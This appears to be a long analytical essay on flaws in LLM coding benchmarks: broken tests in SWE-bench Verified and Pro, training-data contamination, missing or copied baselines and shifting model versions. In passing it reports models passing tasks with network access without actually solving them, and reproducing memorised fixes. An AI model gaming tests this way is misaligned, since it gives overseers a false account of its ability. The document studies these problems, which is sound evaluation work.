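OpenAI's older scores have another denominator that is easier to miss. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each task and averaged only over the attempts that produced a patch. If a model produced no patch twice and passed on two of the other three attempts, it would get 67% for that task instead of 40%. If none of the five attempts produced a patch, the task counted as a failure.

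A model's score on a small sample of a benchmark can differ by chance from its score on the full set. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random 50 tasks from Verified, which makes it cheap to run. A model that solves 70% of Verified would score between about 58% and 82% on most random samples of that size. Two models' scores on the same 50 tasks are still fairly comparable with each other, but not with a score on all 500.

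### HumanEval and HumanEval+

HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's problems but checks each answer with more tests. A program that passes the larger set of tests should also pass the smaller one, so the same answers can score lower on HumanEval+ but not higher. A method that scores 88% on HumanEval+ may therefore be better than one that scores 91% on HumanEval. Readers can't account for this difference if a paper reports a "HumanEval" score without specifying which tests it used.

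### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem they raised. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

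The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of Verified. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail, and unfair tests make failure more likely. The audit also provides little information about tests that let wrong patches through, since most tasks with such tests would be among the 362 that o3 solved reliably and nobody reviewed.

OpenAI also found that all three leading models it probed had been trained on some of the tasks. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from 11 actively maintained projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each Pro task comes with a problem description and a written list of requirements. OpenAI's probes found less contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

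OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had run a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed these tasks in parallel. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

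Neither group closely examined the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher. The reviewers also disagreed about what was wrong. Human engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for benchmarks, because GitHub issues and pull requests were written for people who could ask each other questions.

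### Three kinds of broken task

A test is too strict if it rejects correct patches for details that the task never mentioned. One Verified task concerns pyreverse, a tool in the pylint project that draws diagrams of programs and was ignoring Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests load by name but the issue doesn't mention. A model that fixes the diagrams with a helper of any other name fails, because the test file crashes before it checks any diagrams.

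An underspecified prompt leaves out part of what the tests check. In a Verified task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer's pull request fixed three separate problems with one function, `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the hidden tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem and then failed on the other two. OpenAI attributed this kind of mismatch to the tests in its first audit and to the prompt in its second. Either can be changed, and the repairs of Pro show that the choice matters.

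Low-coverage tests have the opposite flaw and accept incomplete work. One Pro task, from the Go project flipt, requires a cache, which stores results so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests check only what happens when an error occurs, so a cache that never stores anything and always reports that it found nothing would pass.

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts lower scores, and low-coverage tests raise them, so a resolve rate can look reasonable while both errors are large. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how many tasks have overly strict tests. Two LLMs read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the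 tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an LLM loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and re-graded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. This time, 61% of the patches passed. Some of these will be wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through. To estimate how many, they also made the LLM loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed.

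If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper limit. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the scores instead. A fair score would need both corrections, but each study makes only one.

### Two repairs of SWE-Bench Pro

Two teams published repaired versions of SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. Zheng, Shang and colleagues made one of them, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team started from 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. Despite its name, SWE-Bench Pro Verified shares no tasks with SWE-bench Verified.

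Scale AI, the company behind the original Pro, released a more thorough version in October with Reflection AI, another AI company. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks. AI agents looked for possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging them. The main rule was to leave the hidden tests unchanged. If a test checked something the instruction left out, the team added it to the instruction, and if the test itself was faulty, they usually dropped the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, then wrote a solution from each corrected instruction, and the team kept the correction only if that solution passed.

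Adding one sentence to a task's instructions can change whether models solve it. In one task, a program had to find the applications installed on a Mac and, when it couldn't read an application's name, use the name of the application's folder. The hidden test checked for "Sample", but the models followed the instruction and returned "Sample.app". None of the four model-and-scaffold combinations that Dan and colleagues tried solved the original task. With an added instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

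Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The 480 tasks they repaired or removed are a much larger share than OpenAI's 30%, but the two figures count different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only change was to the files that run the tests and read the results. Some of these tasks had run a project's whole test suite and could run out of memory or time. The engineers also rejected the agents' complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks in the last round of audits, so an AI audit alone probably overstates the number of faulty tasks.

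Claude Opus 5, run in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, resolved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). The lowest of the eleven systems tested scored 87.2%. That leaves little room to separate the best models, so Dan and colleagues also report results on a Hard split of 51 tasks, where scores run from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are two points apart on the full set (96.9% and 94.9%), but Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini 30. The Hard split consists of tasks that at least two of five model families failed. This slightly biases it against the models that failed them, since some of those failures will have been bad luck.

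Dan and colleagues also blocked network access while the model worked, except for the connection to the model itself, because models had passed some tasks on the original benchmark without solving them. They had reason to doubt 351 passes by one leading model with the network open, and with access restricted, 237 of these held up and 114 did not. Those 114 tasks are nearly 16% of the benchmark, more than the 12 points between the best and worst systems on V2. Dan and colleagues report that when Zheng and colleagues also restricted what models could reach during a run, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Two scores on the same original 731 tasks can therefore be far apart because of the network setting alone.

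### When a model has seen the answers

Blocking network access during a test doesn't remove what a model learned in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and the fixes, release notes and discussions were online long before most current models were trained. To look for contamination in Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. For example, given only the identification number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the right line numbers.

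This shows that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many or how much this affected their scores. OpenAI gives no rate for any of the three.

Contamination matters most on tasks with unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that its description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django added `edit_only` around version 4.1. A better programmer who didn't already know about the parameter would probably have failed.

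Later scores suggest that this may be common. Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified page shows Claude Opus 5 first at 97.00% on 1 September 2026, shortly before Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, retired the benchmark as saturated. The model failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the details those tests demand, whether it worked them out from each project's conventions, or whether OpenAI's engineers judged the tasks too harshly.

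What makes contamination a problem for comparisons is that it differs between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the most direct evidence. It covers four base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Each one received a few solved problems and a new one, and could keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write out other problems from the same benchmark, complete with the official solutions. The table shows the share of problems that each model reproduced in full:

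| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 7.9% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 6.1% |

ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but it can recite nearly the whole test, so the score is a poor measure of its programming ability. Counting every recited problem as a failure lowers the score to 3.7%, which is too low, because ERNIE could surely have solved many of those simple problems without having seen them. Its true score lies somewhere between 3.7% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

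HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, so its low contamination score does not show that it is clean. A problem counts as contaminated only if the model also reproduces the official solution word for word, and HumanEval+ probably scores low because its official solutions differ from the ones ERNIE memorised. The measured amount of contamination therefore depends on which version of the test you check.

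For larger tasks, Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to remove the suspect ones. They first tested whether a model had probably seen a project's code, by checking if it could complete unusual snippets from it. Then they checked whether the fix for each bug was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, the model had probably seen the fix. For Claude 4 models, this left 174 of Verified's 500 tasks. The ten best submissions scored between 5.2% and 11.8% lower on the remaining tasks, as a share of their original scores. The largest drop was for Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold called OpenHands:

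| Estimated time to fix | Solved, all tasks | Solved, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 164 of 194 (85%) | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 173 of 261 (66%) | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 14 of 42 (33%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) |

Part of this eight-point fall comes from a harder mix of tasks. In the filtered set, 15% of tasks take over an hour, up from 9% before filtering. If the system had solved tasks of each length at its original rate, it would have scored 67.3% on the filtered set. The harder mix therefore accounts for about three of the eight points, which leaves about five for contamination and chance. For the top submission, which scored 78.8%, the same calculation leaves less than two points.

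Wu and colleagues also report that contamination matters more on harder bugs, citing a drop of more than 20% in scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks. Only 25 such tasks remain, so in the case above the drop amounts to two or three fewer solved tasks than expected, which I consider weak evidence.

Their filter can also miss contaminated tasks. A task counts as clean if the fix had disappeared from the project's code by the time training data ended, but a model's training data may include an older copy of the code or, as with `edit_only`, the release notes. The effect shrank over time, from a 42.5% fall for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 one. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models rely less on memory. Another possible explanation is that newer models' training data included more of the "clean" tasks.

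Another approach is to test models on tasks newer than their training data, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) did by comparing the same models on Verified and on fresh tasks. But new tasks can also be harder. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025 than on those from January. Contamination can't explain the drop, because the model's knowledge ends in June 2024, before either group of tasks.

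Testing models on slightly altered versions of familiar tasks has a similar weakness. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had been altered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could mean that both models had learned the originals too well or that the altered tasks are harder. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, a much smaller change than the drop in either score.

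The cleanest way to measure the effect of contamination is to contaminate a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training one copy of a small model on about 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six full benchmarks, each repeated three times. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average, with gains ranging from zero on one mathematics contest to 18 points on another. These were mathematics and science tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code, but the spread suggests that you can't correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed number of points.

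### What a repair does to earlier scores

When people find flaws in a benchmark, its maintainers can either leave it unchanged or repair it. Leaving it unchanged keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but with the same errors, while repairing it makes the old scores useless for comparison with new ones.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured how repairing a benchmark affects the ranking of agents. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do technical jobs by typing commands into a computer, to make version 2.1. Then they ran 19 agents on both versions. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, but some agents moved by up to three places.

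The scores themselves changed more. Buchanan and colleagues report a rise of over ten points, but the line they fitted to all 19 agents implies a rise of about 4.5 points for an agent that scored 60% on the old version. The larger figure probably describes the biggest gains. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making a hard task fair doesn't help an agent that couldn't solve it anyway. You therefore can't convert old scores to new ones by adding a constant.

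Scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro and on V2 are hard to compare because V2 has clearer instructions, fewer tasks and a corrected grading program. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% on V2, the lowest of the eleven systems, while the best score on the original was 80.3% when OpenAI audited it. This small, cheap model may have overtaken the leading models of a few months earlier, but the changes to the test could also explain its higher score.

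Running the older models on the new version would settle the question, as Buchanan and colleagues did for their 19 agents, if somebody pays for the runs and the providers still offer those models. Otherwise, readers with task-by-task results could compare old and new runs on the 251 tasks for which Dan and colleagues changed only the shared grading program. But these tasks needed the least repair, so readers can infer little from them about the rest.

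## Baselines that are missing, copied or out of date

Even when the tasks, tests and counting are undisputed, readers can't judge a new method's score of 60% without a baseline. The method helps a lot if the same model resolves 45% of the tasks without it, but does slight harm if the model resolves 62%. Many papers leave the baseline out, copy it from elsewhere or get it from a model or prompt that is easy to beat.

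### Studies with nothing to compare against

In model-driven engineering, developers describe a program in diagrams or special-purpose languages and then generate code from the description. In *Large language models in model-driven engineering*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 86 studies, published between 2022 and early 2026, that apply LLMs to this work. Of these, 36 (42%) have no baseline. Another 19 compare the LLM with people, 14 with traditional or rule-based tools, and 13 with something else, such as a variant of the same approach. Only four compare it with another LLM-based approach, so the studies contain very little evidence about which LLM method works best.

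Even in highly ranked conferences and journals, a third of the 33 papers have no baseline. The type of data seems to matter more than the venue. Of the 23 studies that use benchmark datasets, 4 lack a baseline, compared with 16 of the 30 that use synthetic ones. This makes sense, because an established benchmark usually comes with earlier results, whereas researchers who build their own dataset have to run every baseline themselves.

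The 42% probably overstates the share of faulty studies. One of the 36 only recorded how often ChatGPT succeeded at drawing software diagrams and what mistakes it made. A study like that describes what a model could do at the time, and it doesn't need a baseline unless it claims that some way of using the model is an improvement.

### The missing simple method

Papers that do include a baseline often leave out methods that are older or cheaper to run. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026) cites a review of 229 software engineering papers that used LLMs, only 13 of which compared them with other approaches. Leaving out these comparisons can hide LLMs' strengths as well as their weaknesses. *From Brittle to Robust* compared LLMs with established non-LLM methods on optimisation problems, and the LLMs performed better.

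A simple baseline can also show that a metric is misleading. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 67 papers from 2018 to 2023 on problems in research on language models for code. In one of them, a dummy program that exploited common runs of words in code got the same BLEU score as a neural code generator. Without that comparison, readers might have taken the generator's score as a sign of skill. Another paper examined neural networks that write test oracles, the part of a test that decides whether a program's output is right. According to the review, the lack of a simple baseline there had left a considerable gap between published and real-world performance.

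### Numbers copied from earlier papers

Running somebody else's method takes time, and sometimes the code isn't available, so researchers copy the published score into their own results table. *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (2021), which introduced an early code model called PLBART, did this openly. It reported a BLEU score of 18.32 for PLBART and 17.83 for an older model, CodeBERT, on the task of describing code in words. It took the CodeBERT score from the CodeBERT paper, and scores for a third model, GraphCodeBERT, from that model's paper because GraphCodeBERT's code wasn't public yet.

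According to She and colleagues, a later team ran both PLBART and CodeBERT on defect detection and found the opposite order to the PLBART paper. On detecting duplicated code, PLBART's published lead was 0.7 points of F1, but its own score varied by as much as 0.84 points between runs. The reversal shows that leads of this size can disappear when another team runs the comparison, but it doesn't show which paper was right or that copied baseline results caused the difference.

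Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, show how much a copied number can mislead. They repeated part of an earlier study in which GPT-4o wrote Python functions, using the same tests and the same temperature. The table compares the two studies on the 195 tasks they have in common:

| Prompt | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
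| Task and two examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Task and an instruction to think step by step | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The scores in the rerun are 6.5 points lower on average, and Rudyk and colleagues don't establish why. They accessed the model through an intermediary service and capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, either of which could have contributed.

A third team that got the same results as the rerun, but tested only the prompt with examples, would score 43.6%. If it copied the original study's 47.7% as its baseline, it would conclude that examples lower the score by 4.1 points. If it ran both prompts itself, it would find that examples raise the score by 1.3 points.

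In program repair, a copied score may come from an easier task. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) examined ten experimental set-ups, including several that use the same family of benchmarks. In some, the researchers tell the model where the bug is, while in others a separate tool or the agent itself has to find it. A method that must find the bug could easily score lower than a copied baseline that was given the location, even if it repairs code better. Six of the ten set-ups also feed the results of running code or tools back to the model, and many descriptions don't make clear what the system may change or how large its budget is. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) also warns that differing protocols make comparisons between papers unreliable.

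Studies that don't copy baseline results may compare methods on fewer benchmarks. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) tested its repair method on a new benchmark but did not compare it with other methods there, because reproducing them was too complex. Omitting the comparison is more honest than using unsuitable numbers, but readers can't tell whether the method outperforms the others on the new tasks.

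### Baselines that get less effort

Researchers who run the baseline themselves can still run it badly, because they have usually spent months improving their own method and perhaps an afternoon on the baseline. In at least one reproduction, a published method performed worse than the baseline it was supposed to beat.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, show clearly how much the baseline's set-up matters. They ran four tools that use an LLM to write software tests on six complete Java projects, with 393 classes (the units that Java code is divided into) and 3,657 methods (the functions inside classes). Their baseline was a plain prompt asking for tests that cover all the code, followed by up to five rounds in which the model saw the errors and corrected its tests, as the tools also allow. They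 ran this baseline both on a whole class at once and on one method at a time.

| Approach, all with GPT-4o-mini | Lines of code the tests ran | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one method at a time | 50.0% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.4% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 12,264 |
| Plain prompt, whole class | 33.5% | 1,510 |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 7,963 |

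A researcher who had tried only the whole-class prompt would have reported that three of the four tools beat the baseline, but none beat it when the prompt covered one method at a time. The two prompts have almost the same wording, but the second requires nearly eight times as many requests, which is partly why it does better.

The overall win also depends on the mix of projects. The plain prompt covered the most lines in three of the six, and tools were ahead in the other three. On one project CoverUp reached 84% and the plain prompt 50%, while on another the plain prompt reached 46% and the best tool 16%. (Konstantinou and colleagues' headline figure, an improvement of 17.72%, is the relative gain over HITS. In percentage points it is 7.5.)

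The four tools were originally shown to be effective with GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. Konstantinou and colleagues suspected that newer models had made the tools unnecessary, and the plain prompt also did better than the tools with two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. But they didn't test the plain prompt on the old models, so it is unclear whether newer models erased the tools' advantage or a plain prompt with five rounds of correction would have matched the tools all along.

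### Thirty-five techniques against a single prompt

Salsabil and colleagues tested the same suspicion on the 321 papers in the main research track of ICSE 2026. They excluded 85 that proposed no automated technique and 103 that used no LLM. Of the remaining 133 papers, 105 had public artefacts. They excluded 39 of these for reasons such as incomplete data, results that people had to judge by hand or a need for special software, and 19 more because the inputs were too large. For one of the 19, which translates whole C codebases into Rust, the input alone would have cost about $500. They drew 35 papers at random from the remaining 47.

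For each paper, Salsabil and colleagues gave an LLM the text and at least one example of an input with its correct output, and had it write two prompts. One described only the task, and the other also listed the steps of the paper's method. They refined their instructions for writing these prompts on five trial papers, but checked only whether the prompts were complete and correctly structured, and didn't adjust them to raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, then answered each task in a single call, without tools, feedback or a second try.

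They then wrote 35 separate programs to grade the answers with each paper's own measures. A budget of $15 per paper covered the full dataset for 15 papers, a random 10% to 70% of it for another 16, and only 5% to 7% for the last four.

Salsabil and colleagues found that the better of two prompts beat the published technique in 13 papers, lost in 13 and had mixed results in nine. They conclude that a single prompt can replace between 37% and 63% of the techniques, depending on whether the mixed cases are included with the wins.

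The upper figure is too high. One of the mixed cases is the security tool mentioned earlier, where the prompt found every flaw but raised far more false alarms. Another involves a tool that turns written requirements into formal ones. The prompt and the tool both scored 100% on four datasets, but on the other two the prompt scored 20% against the tool's 71.7%, and 27.6% against its 61.2%. A developer wouldn't replace either tool with a prompt on that evidence.

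Some of the 13 wins are also unclear. One is over a tool that repairs programs in eleven languages, and the prompt was ahead in ten of them but trailed by about 20 points in Java. In two other wins, only one of the two prompts beat the technique, so the win depends on picking the better prompt after seeing the results.

### Which techniques held up

The prompt did best at code generation, where it beat six of the nine techniques, compared with three of the six for repair. For example, one paper's method for choosing among candidate programs scored 61.9% on Java problems, while the prompt scored 78.9%. The prompt also beat all three techniques that generate many candidates and pick one, and five of the nine that split the work into reasoning stages or separate agents. Newer models may already do much of this work without such techniques.

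Bug-finding techniques were much harder to replace. Seven of the 11 beat the prompt outright, as did both techniques for working out which other code a change affects. The techniques that held up best give the model something that more reasoning can't provide. One traces how data flows through a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) before looking for a particular flaw, and its F1 was 88.5, against 40 for the prompt. Another trained CodeLlama-7B, a small and fairly old model, specifically on security reviews. It scored an F1 of 72.0, against 36.6 for a much newer and more capable model without that training.

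The results of the second prompt, which included the steps of the paper's method, support this explanation. It did better than the plain prompt for 12 papers and worse for 14, with mixed results for the rest. A model told that the original method ran a program analysis still doesn't have the results of that analysis.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study's main weakness is that it changes the method and the model together. When Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt beats GPT-4o with an elaborate technique, the technique may have become useless, or it may still help but have been used with a weaker model. Salsabil and colleagues expected the techniques built on weaker models to lose more often, but found no clear pattern.

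Salsabil and colleagues rebuilt the grading but also copied the published techniques' scores from the papers instead of rerunning the techniques. Rudyk and colleagues' rerun came out 6.5 points lower with the same model and tasks, and some of the 13 wins are much narrower than that. For example, the better prompt scored 52.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 50.2% for a method that combines the answers of several models.

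Sampling adds more noise, about ten percentage points either way for a score near 50% on 100 tasks. The four smallest samples all come from papers where the prompt lost or had mixed results. Without them, the count would be 13 wins, 11 losses and seven mixed results.

Several datasets are old and public, including HumanEval from 2021. Salsabil and colleagues point out that both the older and the newer models may have been trained on these datasets, and the researchers can't tell how much this affected the results.

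The study favours the techniques by testing the prompt without tools or any way to correct errors, though most developers now use models that have both. But leaving out the 19 papers with very large inputs favours the prompt, because a single call would do worst on those. Readers can't calculate how far these biases cancel out.

### Two models, with and without the technique

A better experiment would run both models with and without the technique, on the same tasks and with the same grading. Here are invented results for three possible worlds:

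| | Older model, plain prompt | Older model, technique | Newer model, plain prompt | Newer model, technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technique is obsolete | 40% | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| It helps as much as ever | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| It gets in the way | 40% | 55% | 70% | 64% |

Salsabil and colleagues compare only the two middle columns, 55% and 70%, which are the same in all three worlds. The 15-point gap between them is the 30 points gained from the newer model minus the 15 points the technique added to the older one. This comparison doesn't show what the technique adds to the newer model. That effect is the fourth column minus the third, which is 0, +15 and −6 points in the three worlds.

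Salsabil and colleagues open with an example of how much a missing baseline can matter. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of LLM agents that writes proofs for Verus, a tool that checks whether Rust code meets its specification. Salsabil and colleagues write that this system solved 20% of a new benchmark, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% with a single, straightforward prompt.

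Both figures come from Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues' *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of 849 proof tasks taken from eight real systems. AutoVerus ran on o4-mini, a smaller and older model. Sonnet 4.5 received one short prompt, but it worked inside a general coding agent that could run Verus, read the errors and try again. Its first attempt was correct on only 3% of the tasks. The 61-point gap therefore reflects both a better model and a different scaffold.

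Yang and colleagues also ran most of the experiment that the example lacks. They extended AutoVerus with about 15,600 lines of code to handle these larger tasks, and ran four models both in this specialised agent and in a general coding agent:

| Model | General agent | Specialised agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | +24 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | −6 |
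| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | −14 |

This is much better evidence for Salsabil and colleagues' argument than their own example. The specialised agent more than doubled the weakest model's score and lowered the strongest one's, which a comparison of 20% with 81% can't show. The first row also shows that the original AutoVerus solved 20% with o4-mini and the extended version 41%, so using the untuned original as a baseline would have greatly underrated what such a system can do.

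Part of the 14-point loss may come from unequal budgets. The specialised agent stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes, while the general agent let the model decide when to finish. Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $5.60 per task in the general agent and $1.50 in the specialised one.

In Rudyk and colleagues' data, averaged over three runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved about 82 of the 195 tasks with a plain prompt and 90 with two examples added. GPT-4o solved about 83 with the plain prompt and 85 with examples. Comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo with examples to GPT-4o without them (90 against 83) would misleadingly suggest that adding examples is still well worth doing. With GPT-4o, adding examples gains only about two tasks, which could easily be chance.

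The same experiment also doesn't support a general rule that techniques help less as models improve. Adding examples lowered Qwen2's result by four tasks but raised Qwen2.5's by about two. It raised the small Mistral model's result by about seven tasks and a much larger Mistral model's by about nine. These differences are small.

### Can anybody rerun everything?

Researchers can fairly say that they can't repeat their experiments each time a company releases a model. Salsabil and colleagues stayed with Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos and Fable during their study, because starting again would have taken substantial effort. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 only in the general agent, where it solved 94% of the tasks, and skipped the specialised agent to save money. At nearly $14 per task, one pass over the 849 tasks costs about $11,600.

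It is understandable for a paper's results to have aged since its experiments ended, but that doesn't justify broad claims. "Our method raised GPT-4o's score by eight points" stays true after a newer model is released, but "our method improves code generation" may not.

The missing runs often cost less than expected. A paper with a proper baseline already reports results for the older model with and without the technique, so only the same two runs on the newer model are missing. In Salsabil and colleagues' study, running the plain prompt cost $6.50 per paper on average, though often on a sample of the data. Rerunning the technique costs more, especially if it makes many calls per task, but a random sample would still reveal a large change in how much it helps.

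An older or smaller model can also be the right one to test. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 proved 56% of the tasks at about 52 cents each in the specialised agent, compared with 50% at $1.30 in the general agent. Somebody with thousands of routine proofs to write might prefer GPT-5 in the specialised agent to 81% at $5.60. For them, the specialised agent is an improvement, even though it makes Sonnet 4.5 worse.

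## Model versions, settings and repeated runs

Anyone rerunning a published baseline needs to know more than a model name such as "GPT-5". The results can also depend on the model's dated version, the instructions, the randomness and effort settings, the context limit, the programming interface and the company hosting the model. The host's computers introduce small rounding differences. Even if two teams match all of these choices, the same request can produce a working patch for one and a broken one for the other.

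### Which model answers

Each request to a commercial model over its provider's API (application programming interface) includes a model name. Some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refer to one snapshot of a model. If a team uses only a product name and the provider moves it to a newer snapshot, the team's scripts still run without an error message, but a different model answers. Results reported for "GPT-4o" may therefore come from the August 2024 snapshot or the November 2024 one. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by naming gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613.

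Outsiders can measure what an update changed only while the provider still offers both the old and new snapshots, and providers retire old ones. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as coding models, and sometimes two weeks for previews. But it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead.

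Konstantinou and colleagues' comparison of test-writing tools, for example, used GPT-4o-mini. From mid-January, another team won't be able to repeat the comparison through OpenAI's standard API, even with all the original scripts. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with the company's sales team.

### Instructions and randomness

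A model usually receives a system prompt before the task, a set of standing instructions from whoever built the software. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two send no system prompt, one always tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, and one varies the prompt by model. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a range no wider than chance would produce on so few questions.

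*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) varied the user's instructions and kept the task the same. Asking for several approaches before choosing one made six open models write 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, but their success rate hardly changed (96.5% without the request and 95.2% with it). These tasks were easy, so better prompts had little room to help. On a task with an ambiguous description, a prompt that encouraged the agent to stop early led to three failures in five runs, compared with none in five with the ordinary prompt. That difference could be chance, but a real effect is plausible because the agents that failed hadn't opened the file that listed the requirements.

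Temperature affects how the software picks each next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

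This setting can change which model looks better. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents. These are the average resolve rates in a scaffold called R2E-Gym:

| Model | At the developer's suggested temperature | At temperature 0 |
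|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% (temperature 0.6) | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% (temperature 1.0) | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% (temperature 0.2) | 35.4% |

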